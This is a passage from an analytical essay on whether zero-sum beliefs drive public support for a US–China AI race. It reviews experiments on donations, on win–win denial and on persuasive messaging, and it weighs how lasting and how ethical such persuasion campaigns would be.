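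Because there was no neutral group, the gap of 0.25 could mean that the zero-sum exercise strengthened zero-sum beliefs, that the positive-sum exercise weakened them, or both. This uncertainty is important for anyone who wants to weaken zero-sum beliefs, because the positive-sum exercise may not have done so.

#### Donations and opinions

Each participant could then share a £1 bonus with one of four international anti-poverty charities. Among the 1,050 people who received no further information, 83% of the positive-sum group gave something, compared with 76% of the zero-sum group. The average gift, counting people who gave nothing, was 54p in the positive-sum group and 51p in the zero-sum group, a difference that could be due to chance.

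The exercise had no clear effect on opinions about global redistribution, globalization, migration or an international body to reduce inequality. The zero-sum group's support for all four was 2% to 3% lower than the other group's average, but each difference could be due to chance. Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that zero-sum thinking matters more when a choice costs people money. Answering a poll about an AI race doesn't cost money either, so changing zero-sum beliefs might have little effect on the answers.

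However, the study could have missed a moderate effect on opinions. With 1,050 people split about equally into two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Beliefs differed by 0.25 standard deviations, so opinions would have had to move about two-thirds as much as beliefs for the study to detect the change reliably.

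Telling participants where their household income ranked globally cancelled the effect on donations. Most participants underestimated their rank, by 2.4 deciles on average. Half of all participants learned their actual rank before deciding whether to donate, and about 80% of them gave something, whichever exercise they had done. A relevant fact can therefore stop a zero-sum outlook from affecting what people do, even if the outlook itself doesn't change.

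#### Why correlations can mislead

The effects of the exercise differ from the correlations in the same survey:

| Outcome | Link with zero-sum beliefs in the survey | Effect of the zero-sum exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to a charity | None | Fewer people donated |
| Support for global redistribution | Positive | No clear effect, but slightly negative |

The survey comparisons controlled for age, sex, education, employment, household size and political leaning. But a factor they left out, such as a history of hardship, may have led people both to see life as zero-sum and to want help for the poor.

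The same could happen with AI. Suppose that a zero-sum belief makes people keener to race, so that support rises by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief. Suppose also that distrust of large companies correlates at 0.6 with the belief, and that each standard deviation of distrust reduces support for racing by 0.5. A survey that didn't measure distrust would show this link between the belief and support:

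0.1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.2

People with zero-sum beliefs would seem to support racing less, even though the belief itself increased their support. A campaigner relying on the survey would wrongly conclude that spreading zero-sum beliefs reduces support for racing.

This problem also affects other ideas for messages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But telling people how AI will affect them might not increase support for safety rules, because worry about AI may lead people both to expect larger effects and to prefer safety.

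### Why people deny that both sides gain

People often fail to see that an exchange benefits both sides because they don't think about why each side agreed to it. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) asked Americans to rate whether each person ended up better or worse off in 12 ordinary exchanges, such as paying $30 for a shirt or swapping a bottle of soy sauce for a bottle of vinegar. An economist would normally expect both people to be better off, since both chose to make the exchange.

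Participants were about five times as likely to think that the buyer had lost as to think that the seller had. When people bartered, participants often thought that neither had gained. In the supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021), by the same researchers, 39.5% of participants judged that a man who paid $33,000 for a Toyota had lost while the dealer had gained. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a habit of treating money as wealth in itself.

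In two further studies, the researchers gave a reason for each exchange. The reason was either specific (Sally bought the shirt because she loves Taylor Swift, who once wore one like it) or almost uninformative (she bought it because she wanted it).

| | No reason | Specific reason | "Wanted it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought at least one exchange produced no overall gain | 88% | 41% | 39% |
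| Average number of the 24 people judged not to have benefited | 8.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The empty reason worked about as well as the specific one, which suggests that participants mainly needed a reminder that people don't usually agree to exchanges that harm them. But the comparison is between separate studies of about 90 people each, not randomly assigned groups, so the samples may have differed in other ways. Such differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

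#### From shirts to treaties

A similar reminder might work for an AI agreement. A message could explain that the American and Chinese governments both want limits because they fear losing control of AI. Readers who assume that terms good for China must be bad for the United States might then see why both would sign. But thinking about China's reasons could also make readers suspicious, as may have happened with the fairness message in Lin and Ralston's experiment on reassuring Americans.

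The reminder is less suited to chip sales. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, both companies presumably benefit, but neither bears the full harm if the chip later helps the Chinese navy. Someone who says the sale harms the United States may understand why the two companies agreed to it. The reminder also has no obvious use for a Chinese laboratory's own progress, because that isn't an exchange.

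#### Teaching and deliberation

People with economics training may hold fewer zero-sum beliefs only because of who chooses the subject, so teaching economics to more people might not reduce those beliefs. Johnson and colleagues point out that economists have argued since Adam Smith that money is not the same as wealth, yet surveys suggest that the public's understanding has improved little. If most people in each generation need to be taught this again, a short campaign is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

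Encouraging people to think harder may not be enough either. In a passage quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, Davidai and Tepper argue that reducing zero-sum beliefs also requires attention to threat and scarcity. They suggest that focusing on losses may be especially likely to encourage zero-sum beliefs, because losses are threatening and make resources seem scarce. Both "we will lose to China" and "we could all lose everything" focus on losses, so a message about shared danger might work better if it also described what the two countries could gain.

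Davidai and Tepper also report that beliefs about a particular subject are usually easier to change than a general outlook, so a text about AI may be more likely to work than one about life in general. Even so, the effect on policy views could be hard to detect. Suppose a text weakened zero-sum beliefs about AI by 0.25 standard deviations, the difference between the two groups in Balietti and Marino-Fages' experiment, and that each standard deviation increase in those beliefs raised support for racing by 0.2 standard deviations. Support would then fall by 0.05 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

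### Would a change last?

Nobody knows how long these effects last, because the researchers measured them in the same session as the message or exercise. Balietti and Marino-Fages describe their prime as temporary, and Tolkin's sport experiment suggests that some influences on zero-sum beliefs fade quickly. Longer messages may have more lasting effects. Zhang and Dafoe recommended testing newspaper opinion articles, which Coppock and colleagues had found to have long-lasting effects on public opinion.

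Repetition and social pressure also affect whether a change of mind lasts. An American who reads one article about cooperation may then hear politicians talk about a race every week. If people feel pressure to conform, as in Gavrilets and Seabright's model, those who changed their minds alone would tend to change them back, but the change could last if enough people made it at once.

Zhang and Dafoe showed each participant at most one of their messages, but in a political debate people also hear replies. Someone who warned about an arms race would be told that China won't stop, and someone who warned about China would be told that a race could end in disaster. To find out whether a message's effect lasts after people hear the other side, researchers would have to show some people both sides and question them again several weeks later.

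#### Guessing the purpose

Participants may also guess what researchers want and act accordingly. This is a particular problem in the New Majority poll, where respondents could easily see why they were asked the same question again after two questions about China. It is less of a problem for the donations in Balietti and Marino-Fages' study, because participants who donated gave up real money from their bonus.

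Zhang and Dafoe's results make it less likely that participants were simply repeating what they had read. Participants who wanted to please the researchers should have supported military investment more after reading the nationalism message, but average support was slightly lower than in the control group. Responses to the war risks message could still reflect a wish to please the researchers.

### Is it right to try?

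Persuading someone out of a zero-sum belief could harm them if the belief is correct. Andrews Fearon and colleagues note that the best strategies depend on whether a game is zero-sum. In the earlier example of disputed fishing waters, a country that wrongly expected both sides to gain might keep its patrol boats at home and lose the waters. A campaign would mislead people about AI's military uses if it called AI positive-sum in every respect, or about accidents if it called everything a race.

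The method of persuasion matters as well as the conclusion. The exercise in Balietti and Marino-Fages' study affected whether people donated to charity without giving them any facts or arguments about it. A government that used such a technique on voters would be influencing them without giving them a reason to examine. A reminder that both governments have their own motives for signing a treaty is easier to defend, because voters can check whether it is true and reject it if it isn't.

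Campaigners on both sides already test which messages work. America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the New Majority poll, published a summary of the results with advice on how to use them, and wrote that the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of "optimizing disinformation" by testing how well a false claim about AI and jobs moves voters towards Democrats. The accusation concerns jobs rather than China, but surveys about an AI race can also be used to find words that change votes rather than to measure what people think.

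Calls to drop the race framing can also serve someone's interests. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that talk of a race is changing how policymakers, industries and the public in the United States and China understand the relationship between the two countries. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and China would benefit if only the United States stopped racing. The warning could still be right, and leaving the race framing unchallenged favors the companies and politicians who spend money to spread it.

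Giving people accurate information about the two countries' AI abilities is one of the least objectionable ways to influence opinion. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 46% of Americans rated their own country's AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 53% said the same of China's. Zhang and Dafoe thought the United States was ahead on several measures, and they warned that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions. In another experiment, reassuring people that the United States is ahead weakened zero-sum beliefs about China. But a campaign that relied on this reassurance would have to stop if China caught up, because the claim would no longer be true.

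Governments can also change support for racing without changing anyone's zero-sum beliefs. Gallup's results on autonomous weapons suggest that many Americans' views depend on what rivals do. If China accepted inspections and the inspectors found no cheating, people who support a race because they distrust China would have good reason to reconsider.
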